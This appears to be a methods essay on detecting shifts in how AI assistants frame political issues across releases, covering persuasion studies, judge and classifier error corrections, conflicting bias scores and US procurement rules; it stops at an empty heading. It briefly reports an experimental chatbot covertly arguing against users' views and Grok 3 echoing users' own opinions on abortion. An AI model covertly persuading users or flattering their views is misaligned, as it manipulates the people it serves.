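*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in more realistic studies where people saw competing frames. Those studies are probably the better guide to assistants, because assistants' answers on contested issues often present both sides, and most users also hear about politics elsewhere.

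Framing experiments usually compare people who saw one frame with people who saw another, but a new release changes the frame in only some of its answers. If the supply frame moves a reader's opinion by 5 points compared with the tenant frame, and the new version leads with the supply frame instead of the tenant frame in an additional 3% of answers, average opinion among the people who ask will move by only $0.03 \times 5 = 0.15$ points.

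An eight-week experiment with a chatbot that argued covertly is closer to everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

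The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

The small figure reflects both how often the topic came up and how much the arguments persuaded people when it did. If only a tenth of the participants raised the policy, for example, the effect on those people could have been ten times as large. The combined figure is the right one for estimating the effect on all of an assistant's users, since most of them also seldom ask about any given policy. But an issue may come up far more often just before a referendum on it, and the combined figure could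 then understate the effect.

The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size and the researchers compared only final attitudes, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow it. The true effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to the effect of the open conversation. A change in framing alone would probably have less effect than covert argument, because framing can change without any argument for a position.

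Other experiments have found much larger effects, but mostly from chatbots built or instructed to persuade. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. They attribute the advantage largely to how much information the AI could supply quickly, and a change of emphasis would not increase that amount.

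*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that models shifted voters' preferences without being instructed to persuade. Most of the 935 registered US voters in the study had five exchanges about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Afterwards, Biden's lead in the sample had grown from 0.7% to 4.6%. Among people who had been neutral, 24% moved towards Biden.

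This suggests that an unintended slant can influence people who talk to a model about politics. However, the models leaned towards Biden in several ways, and Potter and colleagues could not tell which of the models' characteristics caused the change. The participants also had to discuss the candidates, and the researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards, although such effects often fade.

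### Small effects on large audiences

A tiny average effect can still involve many people. Suppose 10 million people ask an assistant about rent control before a vote, the new version leads with the supply frame 20 percentage points more often, and seeing that frame instead of the tenant frame moves support by 5 points. Average support among them would move by 1 point, as if a net 100,000 people had changed their minds. If the new version led with supply only 3 points more often, the figure would be 15,000. The assumed 5-point effect is probably too high, since even the openly pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters by less than 5 points on its scale.

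Whether many people would see the new frame is also disputed. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easy for AI, but getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise consider both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon cites their estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning.

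The point about attention applies well to campaigns, which have to pay to reach voters, but less well to a popular assistant, whose users ask it questions voluntarily. A person who asks about rent control will read whichever frame the assistant uses, and the provider pays nothing extra to reach them.

Repetition is another reason for concern, because an assistant can present the same frame to the same person for years. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert argument had little effect even after eight weeks, which is some evidence against a rapid build-up but can't rule out slower effects. A frame used by one dominant assistant might also face less opposition than a campaign message, although users can still encounter other frames in the news, from friends or from other assistants.

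Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to it. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of very large effects, but it is only weak evidence against an effect of one point or less, which would be almost impossible to recognise in election results.

On this evidence, an average shift of less than 3 points across many topics is unlikely to change readers' opinions much, although it might be an early sign that the model's training has changed. Large shifts on single topics deserve more of the monitoring budget, especially when millions of people are about to vote on the topic. Researchers could reasonably look for smaller shifts in that case too. Detecting a 10-point shift instead of a 20-point one takes about four times as many prompts, or 109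 on that topic if it is one of 100 being tested. If researchers choose the topic in advance and test only that one, they need 46.

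## Can errors in the classifier or judge create or hide a shift?

A classifier or judge can create a false shift or hide a real one if its error rates differ between two versions. If the rates are the same, a real shift looks smaller than it is. The earlier estimates of the smallest detectable shift assumed perfect labels, and running more prompts does not correct labeling errors.

### How constant errors shrink a shift

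Let $\theta$ be the true share of a version's answers that lead with the supply frame, $r$ the classifier's recall and $s$ its specificity. The classifier flags some answers correctly and others wrongly, so the measured share is

$$m = \theta r + (1-\theta)(1-s)$$

With a recall of 0.75, a specificity of 0.90 and a true share of 30%, the correct flags make up 22.5% of all answers and the false flags 7%. The measured share is 29.5%, which is close to the true share only because the false flags happen to nearly offset the missed frames.

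If recall and specificity are the same for versions A and B, the measured change is

$$m_B - m_A = (r + s - 1)(\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

Statisticians call the multiplier $r + s - 1$ Youden's J. Here it is 0.65, so an observed change of 3 points requires a true change of 4.6. Lowering the smallest detectable true shift back to 3 points would take roughly 2.4 times as many prompts.

### How unequal errors invent a shift

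Now suppose the true share stays at 30%, but the new version's style lowers the classifier's specificity from 0.90 to 0.85. The measured share rises from 29.5% to 33%. On the panel of 500 prompts, where the standard error was 1.1 points, this would usually count as a significant shift. A larger panel would shrink the standard error and make the researchers more confident in this false shift.

Unequal errors can also hide a shift. If the true share rises from 30% to 35% while recall falls from 0.75 to 0.66, the measured share barely moves.

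The measured share of a rare frame is especially sensitive to specificity, because nearly every answer lacks the frame and could be falsely flagged. If a frame leads in 5% of answers, a one-point drop in specificity adds 0.95 percentage points to its measured share, while a one-point drop in recall removes only 0.05.

Length alone could lower specificity this much if the coding scheme counts a frame that appears anywhere in an answer. Suppose the classifier wrongly detects a supply frame in 2% of sentences that have none. Specificity is then 90% for answers with five such sentences and 85% for answers with eight. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, the texts labelled as framed averaged 147 words and the others 83. The longer texts may really contain more framing, or the models that labelled them may be more likely to label a text as framed because it is longer.

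Hedging is another likely cause, because it can make a stance look neutral, and some judges already mislabel stances as neutral. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three language models on tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it according to the human labels. The models' estimates of that share ranged from 27.9% to 53.9%, depending on the model and prompt, because they labelled many opposing tweets as neutral. Formatting could matter too, since a heading such as "Economic effects" might trigger an economic label even if the text below says there are hardly any.

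Researchers can test whether style affects the classifier before comparing versions. They could have a model rewrite answers from the old version to be longer, more hedged or in bullet points, then ask human coders to confirm that the leading frame is the same. If the share of answers the classifier assigns to a frame still changes, the change in style is responsible.

### Correcting for known error rates

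In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. It solves the equation for the measured share to find the true one:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{m + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

For the old version this gives $(0.295 + 0.90 - 1)/0.65 = 0.30$, and for the new version, with its own specificity, $(0.33 + 0.85 - 1)/0.60 = 0.30$, so the false shift disappears. But if the researchers reuse the old version's error rates, the new version's corrected share is 35.4%, and the correction increases the false shift from 3.5 points to 5.4.

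The formula still works when a frame becomes more or less common, because it assumes only that recall and specificity are the same in the gold-labelled sample as in the answers being measured. But a new version's style can break this assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison less accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, marked the models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so the marks barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

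Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. But a shared correction can still mislead when that difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly tied.

Ruling out a difference that matters also takes many labels. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.85 would take nearly 700 answers from each version that lack the frame. A check on 100 answers that finds no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that specificity is unchanged.

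### Combining machine labels with a random gold sample

A safer approach is to draw a random sample of each version's answers, have people code it, and use the machine's errors on that sample to correct the estimate for all the answers. Statisticians call the basic method prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat{\theta} = \text{machine rate on all answers} + \text{average of (gold} - \text{machine) on the sample}$$

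Suppose the classifier flags 33% of the new version's answers. Coders read a random sample of 200 answers and find the frame in 60, while the classifier flagged 66 of the same 200. The classifier overcounts by 3 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected share is 30%. This correction does not require the classifier to make the same errors on both versions.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the machine labels. If the classifier is nearly useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the gold labels. The table gives the standard error for one version's share in the running example, with 200 randomly chosen gold labels and unlimited machine labels.

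| Method | Standard error (points) | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 3.2 | The sample is a random draw from this version's answers |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.8 | Recall and specificity are the same in the sample as in the answers |
| PPI++ | 2.5 | The sample is a random draw from this version's answers |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one based on the gold labels alone. It uses the gold labels only to estimate the error rates, and dividing by 0.65 magnifies the uncertainty in those rates. To match the precision of the gold labels for a frame that appears in 30% of answers, the machine labels would need recall and specificity of about 0.87 each. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. According to Fiedler, *Efficient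 Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

The number of gold labels, rather than the number of prompts, now limits the comparison. With a separate random sample from each version, detecting a true shift of 5 points with PPI++ would take about 750 gold labels per version, and detecting one of 3 points would take about 2,100. At the earlier rate of two coders spending three minutes each per answer, labeling 750 answers per version would take 150 person-hours in total. Coding both versions' answers to the same prompts should reduce the number of labels needed, because some of the variation between prompts then cancels.

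Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extended the idea to regression, which lets researchers compare versions while allowing for differences in topic or length. Their method, design-based supervised learning, first predicts each answer's gold label, $\hat{g}$, from the machine label and any other useful information. It then gives every answer the value

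$$\tilde{Y} = \hat{g} + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - \hat{g})$$

Here $Y$ is the gold label, $R$ is 1 if coders read the answer and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi$ is the probability that they would read it. If they read 200 of 2,500 answers, $\pi$ is 0.08, so the method multiplies each error they find by 12.5 to account for errors in the answers they didn't read. Individual values can look absurd. For example, an answer with a prediction of 0.8 and a gold label of 0 gets −9.2. But the average is still correct, and researchers can use the values as the outcome in a regression.

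Researchers can still oversample rare frames, as long as they know each answer's probability of being selected for human reading and none is zero. The method does not cover texts that were unavailable when they drew the sample, so they can't use gold labels for an old release to correct the labels for the next one.

Egami and colleagues also show that the correction is needed even when the labels are highly accurate. In their simulation, the machine labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals that ignored the errors contained the true value only 40% of the time.

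*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often label errors change a study's conclusion. It compared groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, on 37 labelling tasks, first using human labels and then labels from 18 language models. Across 2,361 hypotheses, labels from even the best models led to a different conclusion from human labels about 31% of the time. For some models, the figure exceeded 65% on tasks that included frame classification. Some of these disagreements are minor, because a result near the 5% significance threshold can flip if a few labels change. The best model tested was GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

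Simply mixing human and machine labels gave false positives in 30–38% of cases where the human labels showed no difference. Correction methods such as design-based supervised learning brought this rate much closer to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method using machine labels, although they still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. In these tests, the human labels could cover as much as 70% of the texts, which left little for the machine labels to add. Machine labels should be more useful in a comparison with tens of thousands of answers.

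### FIFO's weights

FIFO, the benchmark from *Frame In, Frame Out*, handles label errors differently. Of the summaries that its jury called framed, the specialist agreed about 77.8%. Of those the jury called unframed, the specialist considered 16.3% framed. The benchmark therefore counts each flagged summary as 0.778 and each unflagged one as 0.163. If the jury flags a share $m$ of a system's summaries, the corrected rate is

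$$0.778m + 0.163(1 - m) = 0.163 + 0.615m$$

A 20-point gap between two systems thus shrinks to 12.3 points. Every system's score must fall between 16.3% and 77.8%, even if the specialist would call none or all of its summaries framed.

The weights are right only if the classifier has the same precision for every system, with 77.8% of each system's flagged summaries truly framed. But as the classifier example at the start showed, precision depends on how common framing is, so systems that frame the news at different rates will usually have different precision. The benchmark is meant to measure those differences in rate.

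Assuming constant recall and specificity instead would make the correction widen the gap. The jury's J on the specialist's sample was about 0.62 if it flagged roughly half the summaries, which fits the reported kappa. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then increase the raw gap from 20 points to about 32. The same jury labels could therefore mean a gap of 12 points or of 32, depending on the assumption. The 320 gold labels were spread over 27 systems, about 12 each, which is too few to tell which assumption is closer for any one system.

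The comparison with human writers has another weakness. The rates for human-written summaries use the same weights as those for model-written ones, but the specialist labelled only the model-written summaries, so nobody checked whether the jury makes the same errors on both. The formula preserves the order of the raw rates, so the ranking of the systems is more reliable, but the ranking can still be wrong if the jury's error rates differ between systems.

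### When the judge is a language model

A judge's political lean does little harm to a comparison if the lean is constant. If a judge scores every answer 15 points too far left, the difference between two versions is still correct. Mixing judges may not remove a lean. Khetan and Khetan chose judges from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies' models had leaned differently in earlier tests, but all three judges put the balanced answer mentioned earlier left of centre. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points on a 200-point scale, though this one answer may not be typical.

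A judge's lean is worse when it depends on the topic. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) found that its labelling model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. If a new version mentions crime more often when explaining homelessness, such a judge might score this change of emphasis as a shift toward Republicans, even if the new version takes no side. Politicians' names could have a similar effect, since *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models' sentiment labels were more positive for left-libertarian politicians and more negative for right-authoritarian ones.

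Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In Timoneda's study, the two judges' stance scores correlated at 0.92 with each other, but their annotations correlated at only 0.74 with a human coder's. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three judges correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of 100 answers. The researchers deliberately chose the condition in which the judges agreed least, so that figure is probably on the low side.

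A judge might also favour answers from its own developer's models. If that developer made both versions, some of this bias may cancel out in the comparison, but not if the judge is one of the versions or is closely related to the newer one. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge and tested no other Anthropic models. Timoneda's judges were also among the systems tested, so he recalculated the results with each judge alone, and the main findings held.

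The wording of the judge's instructions can also lead researchers to find a shift that isn't there. Baumann and colleagues used only five to seven prompts per task, but for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A researcher who tries several wordings and keeps the one that shows a shift will therefore usually find one. More detailed instructions or added examples made little difference to the risk of a wrong conclusion, so choosing the wording in advance and reporting the results for every wording tried is more important.

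In a long-running study, a change of judge can also create an apparent shift. Suppose one judge scores January's answers with a recall of 0.75 and its replacement scores July's with a recall of 0.90, both with a specificity of 0.90. If the true share stays at 30%, the measured share rises from 29.5% to 34% only because the new judge has higher recall. A provider might even replace the judge without telling the researchers.

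### Scoring two versions fairly

Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight judge's weights and run it with the same instructions and settings for years, so it can't be silently replaced. It may be less accurate than the best closed model, which would make J smaller and shrink the measured shift more. Its error rates can also still change as assistants' answers take on new styles.

If researchers change judges, they should rescore all the saved answers with the new judge instead of comparing its scores with the old judge's. They can also run the new judge on the existing gold-labelled answers to measure its recall and specificity on the old model version without new human labelling.

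Before a judge or human coder sees the answers, researchers should mix them and hide their dates, as in the earlier procedure for following up an alarm, and also remove model names, including any the assistant gives for itself. The style may still reveal the version, so this reduces the risk of favouritism but does not remove it. *Poli-Bias* tested a similar precaution by hiding country names from its judge, which changed the scores only slightly. It also rescored every pair of answers with GLM-4.7, a judge from another developer, and reached the same main conclusions. If judges disagree about whether a shift happened, it helps to have people read the answers on which they differ.

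Researchers can't tell from these precautions whether the classifier makes different errors on the new version. They need new gold labels for every release they compare. If they can label only 400 answers, labeling 200 from each version, on the same prompts, is far more useful than labeling 400 from the old one.

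## Does a score measure framing, and what would a neutral answer be?

Most scores for political balance measure which side's arguments an answer contains, which is only part of framing. Different scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same family of models. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Researchers can measure a change between versions without settling that question, but they can't call the change good or bad.

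### Three verdicts on GPT

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six models 30 political questions. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. OpenAI had reported very little bias in GPT-5 the previous October, and the Swedish election study found GPT mostly balanced.

| Test | Version | Prompts | Scoring | Verdict |
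|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*, from Schaul | GPT-5.5 | 30 questions in English, answers of at most 30 words | A reporter noted whether each answer had left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both | 24 answers only left, 1 only right, 5 both |
| Five-axis test, from OpenAI | GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking | About 500 questions with varying slants | GPT-5 thinking scored five kinds of bias | Little bias except on emotionally charged questions |
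| Swedish study, from Bruinsma and colleagues | "Chat latest", dated 5 May 2026 | 107 propositions in 77 writing tasks, up to 1,024 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between five stances and refusal | Mostly neutral texts on 77 propositions |

Careless labelling probably doesn't explain the *Post*'s result. The newspaper also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model label the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. But the *Post* told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not "give the essay a title". OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

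*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test and removed these conditions one by one. With the *Post*'s full instructions, the result was similar. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%. The last step was to keep only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. On the remaining questions, the share was 16%.

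Instructions about form therefore account for 46 of the 64 points between 80% and 16%, and the choice of questions accounts for the other 18. Removing the conditions in a different order would give a somewhat different split.

The scoring rule matters at least as much. Two newer models rescored the 95 answers from the last step and rated 73% of them as showing at least some preference for left-leaning views. So the share of these answers that counts as left-leaning is 16% if the score is based on which arguments appear, and 73% if it is based on which arguments the answer favours. The preference was usually mild, and the two models rated only about 11% of the answers as solidly left-leaning.

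These results resolve much of the conflict. GPT-5.5 usually gives both sides when it has room, often with a mild preference for the left, but tends to give only the left-leaning side when limited to 30 words. A Swedish essay with that mild preference could still count as "roughly balanced". OpenAI's very low estimate for real ChatGPT traffic covers mostly conversations that aren't political. The effects of language and model version remain unknown because nobody ran all three tests on one version in one language.

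The *Post*'s score, like the other two, doesn't show which frame leads an answer. GPT-5.5's argument against the death penalty would have received the same label whether it was about wrongful convictions or cost.

### Multiple choice and free text

Questionnaires restrict answers even more than a word limit does. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass had told models to pick one of its four options. When the team removed that instruction and tested ten models, three of the four GPT versions never picked an option, and no model picked one for more than 76% of the statements.

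The researchers then read 100 of the answers that didn't fit the format. Of these, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only 6 were refusals. Forcing the model to choose had therefore often replaced a two-sided answer with a position. When the models could write freely about the statements, their positions changed again.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That difference is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. It is also larger than the change Weber's team measured from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was 1.2 points on one scale and 1.3 on the other. Using the same wording for both versions helps, but this removes the effect only if both versions react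 to that wording in the same way.

These models are now old and their percentages out of date, but researchers still use questionnaires. Danish researchers put statements from candidate tests to several leading chatbots in early 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different tests. That defence is fair if the aim is to find a model's general leaning. In the wording experiment by Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant whatever the wording. But comparing versions means measuring small differences, which changes in wording can hide.

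### Slant as readers see it

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, had readers judge the slant. They collected answers from 24 models to 30 questions, which the *Post* later reused, and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs. Across about 180,000 judgements, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. If only Republicans had perceived the slant, it might have shown only how far the answers were from their own views. Because the two parties would benefit from opposite verdicts, their agreement is better evidence than either party's opinion alone.

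Even so, readers' judgement can't be the only standard. Westwood and colleagues call perception one criterion among several, though they doubt that people were mistaking facts for slant, because most of the questions were about values. Andrew Hall told Harrison that an answer users see as neutral may not be factually correct, and vice versa.

Readers may also miss a frame that both parties share, as paired prompts do. If Republicans and Democrats both usually argue about rent control in terms of who gets to stay in their homes, neither may notice that an answer leaves out housing supply. American readers also judge the political centre by American standards. Single-payer healthcare is a left-wing proposal in the United States, but conservatives in many other countries support similar systems.

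Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived. The answers given under this instruction also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Some of the reduction could therefore come from a more cautious tone rather than from a change in which considerations the answers stressed.

### Candidates for a neutral baseline

The simplest baseline is equal space for both sides. Google's Gemini came closest in the *Post*'s test, with arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers. It was also the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory, which shows that someone has to decide which positions deserve space. It also matters whether the balance is within each answer or only across answers. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* called Grok one of the two most balanced models, but 40% of Grok's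 answers had only left-leaning arguments and 33% had only right-leaning ones, so most users would have read only one side.

Giving each side equal space can misrepresent the evidence. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, so an answer that gives half its space to people who deny this makes the question look more open than it is. If the next model version cut the denial to one sentence, its answer would be more accurate, but a score based on equal space would record a shift to the left. OpenAI's test is meant to avoid this by penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, but the developer then has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

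Following expert consensus gives a neutral answer on the cause of warming, but it doesn't settle whether governments should tax carbon, build nuclear power stations or pay for sea walls, or whether an answer should lead with the cost to industry or the harm to future generations. An assistant that follows the evidence may also score as left-leaning on issues where American parties dispute that evidence. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* raises this objection to the *Post*'s test, because some of the right-leaning positions in it conflict with scientific consensus.

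Public opinion would give a different result on the death penalty. According to Gallup, most Americans have supported it for decades, yet GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both argued against it. But majorities can be wrong about facts, and they differ between countries. An answer that stays the same can also become slanted when voters change their minds. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* gives the example of tariffs, which most Republicans used to criticise and many now support. Its 30% rule for choosing questions also depends on public opinion, so it could select different questions after the next election.

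An assistant could instead try to seem neutral to each user. It might then tell people what they already think, as Grok 3 did with strongly liberal users who asked about abortion. But Hall and his colleagues found that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party.

The previous version is the easiest baseline because it requires no theory of neutrality. But that version may have been slanted too, and a series of small changes can go undetected. If six successive releases each lead with housing supply 2 points more often than the one before, a panel that usually detects shifts of 3 points will probably miss most of them, though the total is 12 points. Researchers should therefore also compare each release with one fixed older version.

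### Why change is easier to measure than bias

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the shares of answers that lead with housing supply in two versions, and let $c$ be the share that someone considers neutral. The change doesn't depend on $c$:

$$(x_B - c) - (x_A - c) = x_B - x_A$$

Whether the new version is closer to neutral does depend on it:

$$|x_B - c| - |x_A - c|$$

Suppose the share of answers that lead with supply rises from 30% to 50%. Someone who thinks 30% is neutral will say the assistant became 20 points more biased, and someone who thinks 50% is neutral will say it became 20 points less biased. Someone who thinks 40% is neutral will say the two versions are equally biased in opposite directions. All three can agree that the share rose by 20 points.

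A judge's constant lean cancels out in a comparison between versions, but it would distort an assessment of a single version. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning.

Researchers measuring change must still decide which issues to include and where one frame ends and another begins. To report a move to the left or right, they must also decide which side each frame or argument belongs to. Reporting that supply frames became more common requires fewer political decisions than reporting that the assistant became more conservative.

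### The US government's definition

Another way to judge a slant is by how it came about, and US federal rules partly take this approach. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is the White House budget office's memo to agencies on how to apply them.

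"Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

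The rule for developers therefore concerns intent and disclosure, and scoring a model's answers can't establish either. The memo also sets no threshold for bias. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a system card, and may ask for the results of bias tests. The memo gives paired political prompts as an example of such a test, but these can miss a frame that both answers share. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

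The principles are still in force, but agencies now apply them differently. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and includes model contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, has softened its wording. Its June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

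The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It also drops the ban on partisan judgements and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

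The GSA clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that "materially increases" bias in a model's output. A contractor could find that a new release leads with housing supply 20 percentage points more often and still not know whether to report it, because that depends on what share of answers leading with supply counts as neutral.

### Do different measures agree?

Researchers can test whether a score works without agreeing on what a neutral answer is. If two scores measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. The table compares the five companies whose models appear in both the *Post*'s test and the Swedish study.

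| Model | *Post*: answers with both sides | Swedish study: propositions with mostly neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 93% | 43 of 107 |
| Claude | 57% | 31 of 107 |
| Grok | 27% | 9 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | 23% | 11 of 107 |
| GPT | 17% | 77 of 107 |

GPT ranks last in one test and first in the other. Without it, the two rankings nearly match, even though the studies used different versions of Claude and Gemini. The *Post*'s short format can't fully explain the difference in GPT's rank, because even without the instructions, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 34% of the time, against 9% for Claude Opus 4.8. The one-sided wording of many Swedish tasks probably contributed, since a model that adds counterarguments will look more neutral than one that does what the user asked.

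Studies can also agree because they share a method. The *Post* and the Stanford study both found that OpenAI's models slanted most and Google's least. But they used the same questions and nearly the same instructions, so any distortion these caused would affect both results.

### Planting a shift of known size

A more demanding test is to create a shift on purpose and see whether the score reflects it. Existing evaluations include simple versions of this test. Bruinsma and colleagues asked for texts saying that a proposal was a good or a bad idea. Their classifier put 83% of GPT's "good idea" texts on the supporting side and 98% of its "bad idea" texts on the opposing side. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the judges used by Khetan and Khetan gave a plainly left-leaning text an average score of 50 and a plainly right-leaning one −62.

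These tests are fairly easy to pass, because even a score that detects only extreme texts would pass. Comparing versions requires a score that also responds to small shifts, in proportion to their size.

Suppose a model leads with supply in 30% of its answers about housing. Researchers add an instruction to emphasise supply, and human coders find that 90% of the new answers lead with it. The researchers can mix these answers with ordinary ones to create a shift of any size up to 60 percentage points. If a share $\lambda$ of the mixture comes from the instructed model, the true share of answers that lead with supply rises by $0.60\lambda$. For the classifier described earlier, with a recall of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, the expected measured rise is $0.65 \times 0.60\lambda = 0.39\lambda$.

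| Instructed answers in the mixture | True rise (points) | Expected measured rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 6 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 15 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 30 | 19.5 |

With the earlier panel of 500 prompts and five answers each, the 3-point rise would be statistically significant a little less than half the time, and the 6-point rise about 95% of the time. The same mixtures can also show which changes other scores miss. For example, a paired-prompt score should hardly move if the instruction changes the essays for and against rent control equally.

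An instructed model may state the frame more bluntly than a retrained one would, which makes the shift easier to detect. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the test with milder instructions, such as "mention supply early" instead of "treat this as a supply problem". They can't know in advance how far each instruction will shift the answers, so human coders would have to label a sample of answers for each one.

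### Changing only the style

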